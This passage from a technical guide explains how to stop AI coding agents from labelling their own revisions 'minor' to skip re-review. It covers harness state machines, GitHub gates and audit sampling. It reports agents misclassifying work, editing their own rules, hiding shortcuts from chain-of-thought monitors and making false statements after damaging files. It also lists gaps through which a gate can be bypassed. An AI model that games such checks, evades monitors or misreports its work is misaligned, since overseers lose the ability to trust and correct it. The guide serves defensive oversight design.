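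For an author agent, the trial should cover a single kind of revision, such as added tests in named folders. The agent proposes a class for each revision, every revision still gets a re-review, and somebody counts the major revisions that the agent called minor. A good record on tests would not justify trusting the agent to classify database changes. The agent should classify in a new conversation both during the trial and afterwards, because its record under one arrangement is weak evidence of how it would perform under another.

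The privilege should end, or go back to a trial, when any of these things happens:

- The team changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the definition of minor.
- Somebody finds a major revision that the agent called minor, whether or not it did any harm.
- The agent's record contains a false statement, such as a test result that the logs contradict.
- A fixed date passes without a fresh check.

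A team may also want a numerical limit. Vercel decided beforehand to stop its experiment if the revert rate exceeded 5.1%, three times its usual rate for all changes. That limit would be far too high for revisions chosen because they look safe, since Vercel reverted only 0.39% of the LOW changes that people reviewed. It set a stricter limit of 1% for the unreviewed changes.

An author agent may not remember in its next session that it lost a privilege, so withdrawing the privilege limits further harm but does little to deter the agent. The team should therefore make the privilege easy to suspend whenever the agent has misclassified a revision, even without proof of damage.

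## Enforcing the classification outside the agent

A team can withdraw an author agent's privilege to classify its revisions, but the agent can still merge them if its account has permission. An instruction to seek re-review has a similar weakness because it works only if the agent follows it. A gate blocks work until it meets a stated condition, which ordinary software can check without the agent's help. If the condition is re-review, the gate stops the merge whether the agent forgot to seek it, misjudged the revision or called it minor to finish sooner.

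### Why an instruction is not enough

A language model draws each output from a probability distribution. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this includes decisions about what to do next, such as whether to ask for a re-review or merge. A clearer instruction or a stronger model makes the right step more likely, but not certain. A program can guarantee the re-review by calling the reviewer after every revision.

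Small chances of error add up over many revisions. If an agent seeks re-review with probability *q* after each revision, independently of the others, the probability that it does so after all *n* revisions is *qⁿ*. With *q* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, that is about 37%. Real omissions are probably less independent, since an agent may keep skipping re-review for one kind of revision and never skip it for another. Models in BABA-Bench similarly repeated their own omissions.

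Qi and colleagues present this mainly as an argument and do not measure how often agents skip steps. They report that a computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its loop written in code, completed 86.8% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. The public leaderboard lists 72.1% for the same model when it controls its own loop. They limit their claim to workflows whose structure is known in advance, and accept that open-ended research may go better with the model in control. A review loop has a known structure but fixing a bug often doesn't, so it makes sense for a program to decide when a review happens and for the agent to decide how to make the fix.

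Classifying a revision takes judgement, so if a model does it, the result is still a sampled output. A program can guarantee that the right party classifies every revision, but not that the classification is correct.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes software that checks each action an agent proposes against written rules before carrying it out. Such software can only enforce a rule worded so that some action definitely breaks it. It can enforce "Nobody may merge a version without approval" by refusing the merge, but it can't enforce "The author must eventually seek a re-review", because the agent could still do so until the run ends.

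### A state machine for revisions

A state machine is a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them only by fixed rules. The one below suits a loop with an exemption for minor revisions. In the REVISE state, the author works on the findings or failed tests, then resubmits.

```
STORED BY THE HARNESS
  reviewed   version the reviewer last examined (none at first)
  current    version the author last submitted
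  approved   version cleared for merging, or none
  must_see   findings whose fix the reviewer has to examine

SUBMIT (author's account)
  current = new version
  approved = none
  if tests fail:        go to REVISE
  if reviewed is none:  go to REVIEW
  otherwise:            go to CLASSIFY

CLASSIFY (classifier's account)
  class = major
  if the classifier answers "minor" for current before the deadline:
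      class = minor
  if the change from reviewed to current touches a listed file:
      class = major
  if class is minor and must_see is empty:
      approved = current, go to READY
  otherwise:            go to REVIEW

REVIEW (reviewer's account, for current only)
  reviewed = current
  if the reviewer accepts:
      must_see = empty, approved = current, go to READY
  after five rejections: a person decides
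  otherwise:
      must_see = the reviewer's list, go to REVISE

READY
  merge only if current = approved
```

A revision counts as major unless the classifier's account sends the exact word "minor" for the current version. If the classifier crashes, answers late or sends a garbled answer, the revision goes to re-review. The classifier can be the separate model recommended earlier, since the harness checks the listed files itself.

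The *must_see* list covers a case that classification alone would miss. If a reviewer reports a serious bug and a misspelt comment, and the author agent corrects only the spelling, the edit is minor but the bug is still there. The reviewer therefore marks any finding whose fix it doesn't need to see, and every other finding goes on the list. A revision skips re-review only if the reviewer has waived it and the classifier then finds the actual edit minor.

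A minor revision doesn't update *reviewed*, so the baseline stays fixed until the next review, as the model rule requires. The harness also counts the rounds, so the limit doesn't depend on an agent's memory the way it did in Superpowers.

### The payment revision in the state machine

Here is how the harness would handle the payment retry code, followed by a later correction to the shop's help page.

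| Version | What the author submits | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original retry code | It goes to review. The reviewer rejects it because a retry could charge a customer twice, and puts that finding on the *must_see* list |
| 2 | The three-line fix, with the key created inside the loop | The tests pass, but the edit touches a payment file, so it is major. The reviewer finds the misplaced line and rejects the version |
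| 3 | The same fix, with the line moved above the loop | It is major again. The reviewer accepts it, and the harness approves version 3 |
| 4 | A spelling correction on the help page | The harness cancels the approval. The classifier answers "minor", no finding is open, and the harness approves version 4 without a re-review |

The author agent can still write "minor safety fix" in its message about version 2, but no rule in the harness uses that message. Even if the team had forgotten to list the payment file and the classifier had wrongly labeled the revision "minor", version 2 would have gone to review because of the open finding.

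The state machine ensures that the reviewer examines version 2 before any customer pays through it, but it can't make the reviewer notice the misplaced line.

### Building it with GitHub's settings

GitHub, a widely used service for storing code and reviewing changes to it, has settings that can enforce most of these rules. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes how a team can block changes to the shared version of its code until a pull request meets certain conditions. *Available rules for rulesets* lists similar controls in a newer system called rulesets.

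The simplest setup has no exemption. The team requires an approval for every pull request and turns on the setting that dismisses stale approvals. GitHub then records the diff at the time of approval and cancels the approval if the diff changes. This can happen without any action by the author if somebody else merges related work. OpenSSF recommends this setting for a project's main branch.

A second setting requires someone other than the person who made the latest edit to approve it. On its own, this setting leaves older approvals in place, and GitHub calls it a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers. GitHub considers dismissing stale approvals safer when a team worries about unapproved content. An agent loop can use both settings.

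Neither setting can distinguish a corrected spelling from a new payment rule. An exemption requires the harness to supply the result through a required status check, a mark that an outside program attaches to one version of the work. The harness reports success only in the READY state. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, checks from earlier commits don't satisfy the requirement, so each new edit needs a new result.

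| Rule in the state machine | GitHub setting | Weak default |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges unapproved work | Require a pull request and a passing status check | Branch protection rules don't apply to administrators |
| Only the harness can report that work is ready | Name one app as the expected source of the check | Any account with write permission can set the check |
| An edit cancels the approval | Dismiss stale approvals | Off |
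| Listed files always get a review | Require approval from code owners or named teams | Off |
| The author can't remove an objection | Restrict who can dismiss reviews | If the reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss a blocking review |

The last setting became generally available in rulesets in July 2026, according to GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026).

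For listed files, a team can write a CODEOWNERS file, which names the people responsible for each part of the code. The online shop's file might begin like this:

```
/payments/              @shop/payment-reviewers
/login/                 @shop/security
/docs/review-rule.md    @shop/owners
/.github/               @shop/owners
```

GitHub's *About code owners* explains that a pull request follows the CODEOWNERS file in the shared version, so an author who edits the file can't loosen the rule for that same pull request. Once merged, though, the edit would apply to later pull requests. The last line of the example therefore gives the CODEOWNERS file its own owner, assuming the file is in the .github folder.

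Mistakes in this file tend to remove protection without stopping any work. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist or lacks write access. If two lines match the same file, only the later one applies. The team should check GitHub's list of errors after every edit and then open a trial pull request for each protected folder.

Owner approvals also narrow the exemption. If the team dismisses stale approvals, the spelling correction in version 4 cancels the payment owner's approval of the whole pull request, so the owner has to approve it again. The shop could avoid this by correcting its help page in a separate pull request.

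### Separate accounts and keys

These settings depend on GitHub distinguishing the parties, so the author agent, the classifier, the reviewer and the harness each need their own account or app, with a key that the others can't read. The author agent's account should be able to propose changes but not administer the project.

GitHub can run workflows (automatic jobs such as tests) on each proposed change, and these jobs can leak any secret keys they have access to. For this reason, a person must by default approve the workflows before they run on changes by Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced in March that administrators could turn off this step to get test results sooner. A team that turns it off should keep the classifier's and harness's keys on a separate service.

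GitHub also treats the person who gives Copilot a task as partly an author of the resulting pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person's approval doesn't count towards the required number of approvals, so somebody else must approve it.

In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot itself. In September, it added an option, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count as a required one (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). New commits cancel that approval, as they would a person's. A team that uses Copilot both to write and to review code should still require a person's approval for listed files, since the two agents may misread the code in the same way.

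### Mistakes that return the decision to the author

A loop can have a classifier, a reviewer and a required check and still leave the decision with the author agent. These are the likeliest ways for a team to do that by accident:

- **An editable label.** If the harness reads the class from a label or description that the author's account can edit, the author effectively writes the class. The harness should store the class itself and display the label only for information.
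- **A shared account.** If the author and reviewer use the same account, GitHub can't require a second party's approval, and nobody can later establish which agent gave it.
- **A rules file the author can change.** An agent that can edit the rules can relax them, as happened at airCloset. The harness should read its rules from the shared version, and changes to them should need a person's approval. In private projects on some plans, GitHub can also refuse any commit that touches a named file, except from accounts on a bypass list.
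- **A skipped check that counts as a pass.** A team might set the review job to run only when the class is "major". GitHub's *Status checks* warns that a skipped job reports "Success" and doesn't prevent a merge, even if the check is required. A missing class would then have the same effect as a minor one. The harness should instead report a failure until the work is ready.
- **Exempt accounts.** An author agent that runs under an administrator's account, or one on the bypass list, may not be subject to the gate at all. GitHub has a setting that applies branch protection to administrators too.

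A team can test for all of these with harmless trial changes. It should confirm that GitHub blocks the merge when the class is missing, when the classifier is switched off, and when somebody edits the work after approval.

### Systems that tie approval to one version

Some research systems already prevent the author agent from taking the final step itself. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang et al., 2026) describes AgentX-Model, which runs experiments on the models that recommend content to users. One agent, the Assembler, writes a proposal for an experiment, and another, the Auditor, reviews it in a separate context. The harness delivers the proposal only if the Auditor has approved it and it passes automated checks. It delivers the exact version that the Auditor reviewed, and any later edit needs another review.

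In one case, the Assembler was supposed to combine improvements from two earlier experiments, but its draft repeated one and left out the other. That draft had passed the automated checks. The Assembler rewrote the proposal, and on re-review the Auditor found that the new version put a component in the wrong place and didn't require the improvement in accuracy that the experiment was meant to test. The second revision passed, about 27 minutes after the first request for review. An exemption from re-review could let errors like these through, although the case was chosen as an illustration and the paper doesn't report how often re-review finds them.

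The system's engineers first coded the Assembler's whole sequence of reading, checking and repair. New papers kept requiring new branches, so the engineers let the agent choose its own steps. The harness kept control of permissions, budgets, output checks and delivery. That division fits the limit Qi and colleagues put on their own argument. A related agent that repairs the system's tools can't change the evidence or the rules for accepting its repairs.

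EviGraph (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system that runs experiments and writes research papers, has a stricter condition for release. Its reviewing agent returns a value called "ready" and a list of issues. The harness releases a draft only if "ready" is true, the list is empty, and a separate check can trace every substantive claim and reported value to a source. The writing agent's revisions go back to the reviewer. If a blocking issue remains when the limit on attempts is reached, the run ends as "Incomplete" without a final paper. In the rest of the system, a malformed answer from an agent has no effect.

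Even so, strict release conditions don't guarantee good papers. In a later evaluation, a language model could trace only 37.85% of the claims in EviGraph's papers to evidence from the run, compared with 27% for the best competing system. Ren and colleagues consider the measure conservative because it also counts broad and implicit claims. But 12% of the reported experimental values didn't match the records, so the reviewer and the tracing check probably missed real errors. Ren and colleagues didn't test EviGraph without its release conditions, so the effect of those conditions is unknown.

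### When blocking hurts

Elkoussy and Perez measured what happens when software blocks an agent's actions. They gave seven models procedures of up to 50 steps, built from simple arithmetic tools. Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings:

- With no blocking, the software only scored the finished run.
- With "block-and-warn", it refused an action that broke a rule and explained why. If the agent immediately repeated exactly the same action, the software let it through.
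- With "soft-block", it also refused such actions, but ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

The compliance score is the share of rules that a run satisfied, with more weight on rules about the order and number of steps.

| Model | Compliance, no blocking | Compliance, block-and-warn | Correct answers, no blocking | Correct answers, block-and-warn | Correct answers, soft-block |
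|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9% | 96.1% | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6% | 86.7% | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7% | 71.7% | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% | 89.1% | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5% | 82.3% | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9% | 89.6% | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4% | 82.9% | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |

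Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models but reduced correct answers for five. The average share of correct answers rose by about two percentage points because two models made large gains. Soft-block reduced correct answers for every model, by 13 points on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually reached the right answer by doing steps in the wrong order, so blocking those steps disrupted a working method. Elkoussy and Perez attribute much of the harm from soft-block to runs that ended before the agent could recover, but they can't yet predict when blocking will help.

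A gate before merging should do less damage than the software in the experiment, which could intervene at every tool call. The gate stops only the last step and leaves the agent free to write, test and revise in any order. However, the experiment did not include a single gate at the end, and its artificial arithmetic tasks may not resemble a coding session.

The results still suggest that a gate refusing a merge should give the reason and let the agent continue, since ending the run was the worst response for most models. The agents repeated a blocked action in only about 2% of cases, though one model accounted for most of the blocks. Unlike block-and-warn, a merge gate must refuse the same request however often the agent repeats it. After a fixed number of rounds, the work should be held for a person, with all its versions saved.

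Stopping can also be dangerous if the agent has changed something outside the code. If it has to wait for a reviewer after moving half the shop's customer records to a new database, both databases may be left unusable. The harness should require approval before the first such step, or have a tested way to undo the steps already taken.

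## Checking past classifications and setting the sample size

The classifier will sometimes label a major revision as minor, and that revision will skip re-review. The team therefore has to check a sample of the revisions labeled minor, as EASA does with the minor changes that design companies approve themselves.

### What to record

The harness should write a record for each revision and keep it where the author agent's account can't edit it. These are the records for two versions from the payment example:

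| Entry | Version 2, the payment fix | Version 4, the help page |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A retry must never charge a customer twice | None open |
| Class | Major | Minor |
| Who set it | The harness | The classifier's account |
| Rule applied | Step 2: touches the payments folder | Step 3: spelling correction in a document |
| Last reviewed version | 1 | 3 |
| New version | 2 | 4 |
| Appeal | None | None |
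| Outcome | Rejected on re-review | Merged without re-review |

In practice the version numbers would be commit hashes, codes that each identify one saved state of the project. With both hashes, an auditor can restore the project as it was before and after the revision. The diff alone may not be enough, because a change can break dependent parts of the program that the diff doesn't show, as *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) points out.

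The record should also name the classifier's model and the version of its instructions, so that the team can find every classification made with a faulty setup. The author's explanation should go in a separate file that the auditor doesn't open at first.

Before each audit, a program should also check that every merge has a record, because a merge without one has bypassed the gate.

### Classifying again without the author's explanation

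The auditor should be someone who did not work on the revision and gains nothing from its approval. An audit can then run as follows:

1. A program lists every revision that skipped re-review since the last audit and draws a random sample. Nobody chooses which ones to check.
2. The auditor receives the requirement, any findings, the rule and both versions of the project, but neither the author's explanation nor the recorded class.
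3. The auditor classifies the revision and notes which entry of the rule applies.
4. If the auditor's answer is "major", a second person decides which class the rule gives.
5. A reviewer re-reviews every revision that should have been major.
6. The reviewer also re-reviews ten or twenty revisions that the classifier got right. A defect in one of these points to a gap in the rule itself.

The auditor may be a model, and models are easily swayed by the text around the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe, presenting the same code with both reassuring and alarming text. They measured susceptibility as how far the models' verdicts moved between the two versions. The wording of the task had the largest effect, with an average susceptibility of 33.2%, compared with 23.5% for an earlier verdict of "safe"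 or "vulnerable" and 18.4% for the author's reputation.

The alarming text made models more likely to call any code vulnerable, often without identifying the actual fault, and didn't help them find real flaws. The effect was generally larger for flaws that take reasoning to detect, such as the misplaced payment key, than for those with an obvious pattern.

Telling a model to ignore the surrounding text is a weak remedy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites one study in which removing unverifiable comments worked better than an instruction to distrust them, and another, with only 100 samples, in which misleading comments had no significant effect on the strongest models. Removing the text takes little effort, so a team might as well do it.

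Hiding the author's explanation has a drawback, since Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) found in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* that developers value descriptions for preserving the purpose and rationale of a change. The auditor, like the classifier, can read the explanation after recording a class.

### How many revisions to check

Let *p* be the share of minor revisions that should have been major. If an auditor checks *n* revisions drawn at random from a large number, the chance that none of them is wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one wrong revision, this must be no more than 0.05, so

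*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up. At *p* = 5% the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 revisions. A quick approximation is 3 divided by *p*.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor spots only a share *s* of them, *p* becomes *s* × *p*. If the auditor spots 70% of errors, a true error rate of 5% looks like 3.5%, and the required sample grows to 85.

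| Share misclassified | Auditor spots every error | Auditor spots 70% | Auditor spots a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 | 89 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 179 |
| 2% | 149 | 213 | 448 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 898 |

Checking 59 revisions at five minutes each takes about five hours, and checking 299 takes about 25. A small team may not have that many revisions to check. If it classified only 100 revisions as minor in a quarter and five of those classifications were wrong, checking 45 would be enough, because each correct classification the auditor checks makes the next one more likely to be wrong.

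### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a perfect auditor checks 59 revisions that were classified as minor and finds no errors. The team can then be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of its minor revisions were wrongly classified. It can't conclude that none were, because if the true share were 1%, a sample of 59 would still contain no errors 55% of the time.

A low overall error rate can also hide a serious problem in one group of revisions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 revisions classified as minor changed how the shop calculates refunds, in a file nobody had listed, and all 20 classifications were wrong. The overall error rate is only 2%, and a sample of 59 would miss all of them about 30% of the time. The team should divide the revisions by folder or by the rule entry that applied, and sample more heavily from groups where an error would do more harm.

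The result applies only to the period and setup the team sampled. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a bank's written claim about an agent's reliability should list the changes that void it, including a new model or harness that could alter the behaviour the bank tested. A clean audit should also lapse after such changes.

Finding one error in 59 also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The best estimate of the error rate is 1.7%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.04% to 9%.

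### Warning signs between audits

The harness can watch for some problems continuously, using the records it already keeps.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The share of minor revisions rises | The team is editing more documents | Whether the share rose within each kind of work |
| Changes cluster just under a limit | People split large changes to make them readable | Whether the pieces went through review as one change |
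| Repairs follow minor revisions | The file is changing quickly anyway | Whether the repair corrects a fault that the revision introduced |
| Appeals always succeed | The reviewer raises poor findings | Whether a second judge reaches the same rulings |

Small changes in these figures mean little. With 200 revisions a month, a rise from 20% to 23% in the share classified as minor could easily be chance, but a rise to 30% probably isn't.

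Clustering is easiest to see with a numerical limit. If changes affecting 100 or more files must go to a person, a cluster of changes affecting 97, 98 or 99 files deserves a look. The model rule for the online shop has no numerical limit, but an agent can still keep a change just outside the rule's list, for example by putting payment logic in a general helper file. A sign of this is new code in unlisted files that the listed folders depend on.

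Tracking repairs can reveal faults that a count of reverts, such as Vercel's, would miss. A program can flag any minor revision whose lines somebody edits again within a month, and a person can read the flagged cases.

### Why the agent's reasons are weak evidence

An audit would be much quicker if the auditor could read the author agent's reasoning and look for signs of a deliberate downgrade. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, shows an example in which a model repairing a small software project wrote its plan to cheat in its chain of thought.

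Reasoning that contains no such plan is much less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

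If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the model mentioned about 10% fewer than before and left out roughly four times as many. An auditor who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have reported a slight improvement.

The run was small and no production model came from it. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. Grading a model's reasoning doesn't always do this damage. OpenAI and Anthropic have also done it by accident, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not made OpenAI's models harder to monitor.

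The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that, in simple test environments, penalising a model for admitting a cheat in its final answer also removed the admission from its reasoning, though the penalty did not apply to the reasoning itself. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that this kind of problem follows from the incentives. If an agent earns reward for finishing a task and loses some only when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule, training can favour violations that the monitor misses. More training can then make the agent better at evading the monitor. Baum's argument is theoretical, but it is a good reason to keep audit results out of any training the team does on its author agent.

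The agent's reports after the event are no safer to rely on. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files. In cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened 68% of the time and made false statements about events 11% of the time. People tend to report spectacular failures, so these rates are not typical.

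Stated reasons can mislead a model auditor as well. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions could make model judges accept many more failed runs. So the auditor should classify the edit itself. An admission in the reasoning is a good reason to investigate a revision, but the auditor should not treat the absence of one as a reason to pass it.

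### Approval fatigue and planted errors

Human auditors are fallible too, and can become less critical because most of the revisions they see will be harmless. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, using 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of the reviewers' experience.

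Fatigue or habit plausibly explains at least part of the rise in approval of the agents' code. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, and the typical pull request didn't get smaller. But the agents' code may also have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality.

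Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited in a queue. A team that wants to measure attention should therefore start timing each review when the auditor opens it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for times that don't grow as the work gets more complex. It also recommends rotating people between tasks.

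Sending people more cases can make a process less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that someone who has approved 300 routine requests is likely to approve a dangerous one that a person asked only five times would have read carefully. The 299 revisions needed to detect a 1% error rate should therefore be split among several auditors over several weeks.

Planting errors directly tests whether auditors are paying attention. Hsu and colleagues propose inserting harmless but materially wrong requests among the real ones, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. For an audit, the team can mix past revisions that people agreed were major into the sample of minor ones. Auditors should know that the sample contains planted cases, but not which ones.

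An auditor who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 70%, and using that rate in the sample-size formula gives the sample of 85. Because the test has only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is wide, from about 46% to 88%. At 46%, the auditor would need to check about 130 revisions. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real mistakes, the measured rate will also be too high.

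Model auditors need the same test. *BabelJudge* (2026) checks model judges by damaging a correct record of an agent's work, for example by removing a step or swapping the name of a tool, and seeing whether the judge still prefers the original. A team could add one line of working code to a spelling correction and see whether the model still classifies the revision as minor.

### What auditors need to see

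An attentive auditor can still miss an error if the screen shows too little. In 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, an uninformative approval request contributed to the harm, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the display affects people's decisions to approve or refuse an agent's actions. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four displays and judged actions proposed by an office agent. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained the raw invoices.

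| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from more information. Arranging that information around the consequence added 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the interval includes zero, so this further gain is uncertain. The volunteers judged emails, documents and purchases, so the figures may not apply to code.

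The software built all the facts it displayed from recorded events, never from the agent's own account. An audit screen could do the same for the payment fix. It would show the reviewer's finding word for word, the exact edit, the files that depend on it, and a sentence such as "This edit changes the message sent to the payment provider", with a link to the relevant line.

### After a bad result

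The team should decide what counts as a bad result before it draws the sample. One possible rule for a sample of 59 is to investigate a single error and suspend the exemption after two. With a perfect auditor, the team would suspend the exemption 80% of the time if 5% of "minor" classifications were wrong, and 12% of the time if only 1% were.

A reviewer should review each wrongly classified revision again immediately, because the code is already in use. The team should then search its records for other revisions with the same rule entry, classifier version or folder, and check all of them. If 20 refund changes share one mistake, finding one should lead the team to the other 19.

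The remedy depends on the cause:

- If the auditor and the second person read the rule differently, rewrite the entry and test it again on past revisions.
- If the rule was clear and the classifier misapplied it, return the classifier to a trial in which every revision gets a re-review.
- If the rule was followed but the revision was harmful, add the file or effect to the major list.
- If the author agent bypassed the gate or wrote a false record, remove the permission that allowed it and re-review everything it merged since the last clean audit.
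- If the auditors missed too many planted errors, repeat the audit with other people, since a clean result from the first group means little.

If errors recur after a correction, the team should stop exempting that kind of revision from re-review. It should withdraw the whole exemption if it can't identify the cause, or if it has too few minor revisions or too little auditing time to detect an error rate that would matter. Every revision then gets a re-review, and the team can use the results to decide whether to restore the exemption.
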